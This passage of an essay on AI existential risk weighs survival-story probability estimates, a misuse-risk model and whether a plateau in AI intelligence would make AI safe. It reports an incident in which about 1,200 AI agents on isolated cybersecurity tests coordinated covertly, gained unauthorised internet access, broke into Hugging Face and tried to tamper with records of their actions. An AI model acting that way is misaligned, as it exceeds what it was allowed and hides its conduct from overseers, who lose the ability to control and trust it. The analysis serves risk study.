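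Cappelen and colleagues estimate the overall risk by multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If all four have a 50 per cent chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. With no chance of a technical plateau, it would be 12.5 per cent, and with a 90 per cent chance it would be 1.25 per cent. Confidence in a plateau therefore greatly lowers the estimate, but someone who is only fairly confident still has to rely on alignment and oversight. If the two plateau stories together have an 80 per cent chance of success, alignment and oversight must together have at least a 75 per cent chance to keep the risk at or below 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that the method gives an upper bound because people might survive in some other way.

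They think that if a technical plateau were certain, safety researchers should concentrate on less dramatic problems, such as malfunctions and misinformation. That would be reasonable if we knew the plateau met their strict definition. Kruel's argument can't establish this, because it is about how intelligent AI can become, not how much harm it can do.

### No explosion does not mean safe AI

Whether an intelligence explosion is feasible is a separate question from whether advanced AI is safe. Someone can accept all of Kruel's premises and still consider AI dangerous, or expect an explosion and still think that people will manage to give the resulting AI good goals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's survival without being superintelligent, or even general or human-level.

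One way this could happen is that weaker AI gives dangerous abilities to more people. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) models the risk to civilisation with N people who could each end it, with probability P a year. The median time that civilisation survives is

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a P of one in a million, the median is about 231 years. One more biologist shortens it by 28 days, and a superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a biologist has the same effect as 100 more biologists. But the median would fall to 23 years if software far below superintelligence gave ten times as many people the abilities of a molecular biologist.

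Superintelligence looks unimportant in the model only because the model assigns a low probability to it causing disaster. If that probability were one in ten a year, the median would fall to about six years. The point about weaker software still holds, and defences may not keep up. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

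AI systems can also escape human control without being superintelligent. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Their advantages included large numbers and fast communication, which AI systems would still have if intelligence levelled off.

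AI would still be safer in some ways if its intelligence levelled off near human level. Cappelen and colleagues point out that states deter one another partly because they have comparable power, which people and superintelligent AI wouldn't have. People would have a better chance of deterring AI with roughly human intelligence, although a million fast copies of it could still be much more powerful than the people overseeing them.

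A plateau would also give safety researchers a fixed target. As long as AI keeps improving, new abilities can create dangers that existing safeguards don't cover. If those abilities stopped changing, researchers could catch up, but the safeguards would have to become extremely reliable, because even a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years.
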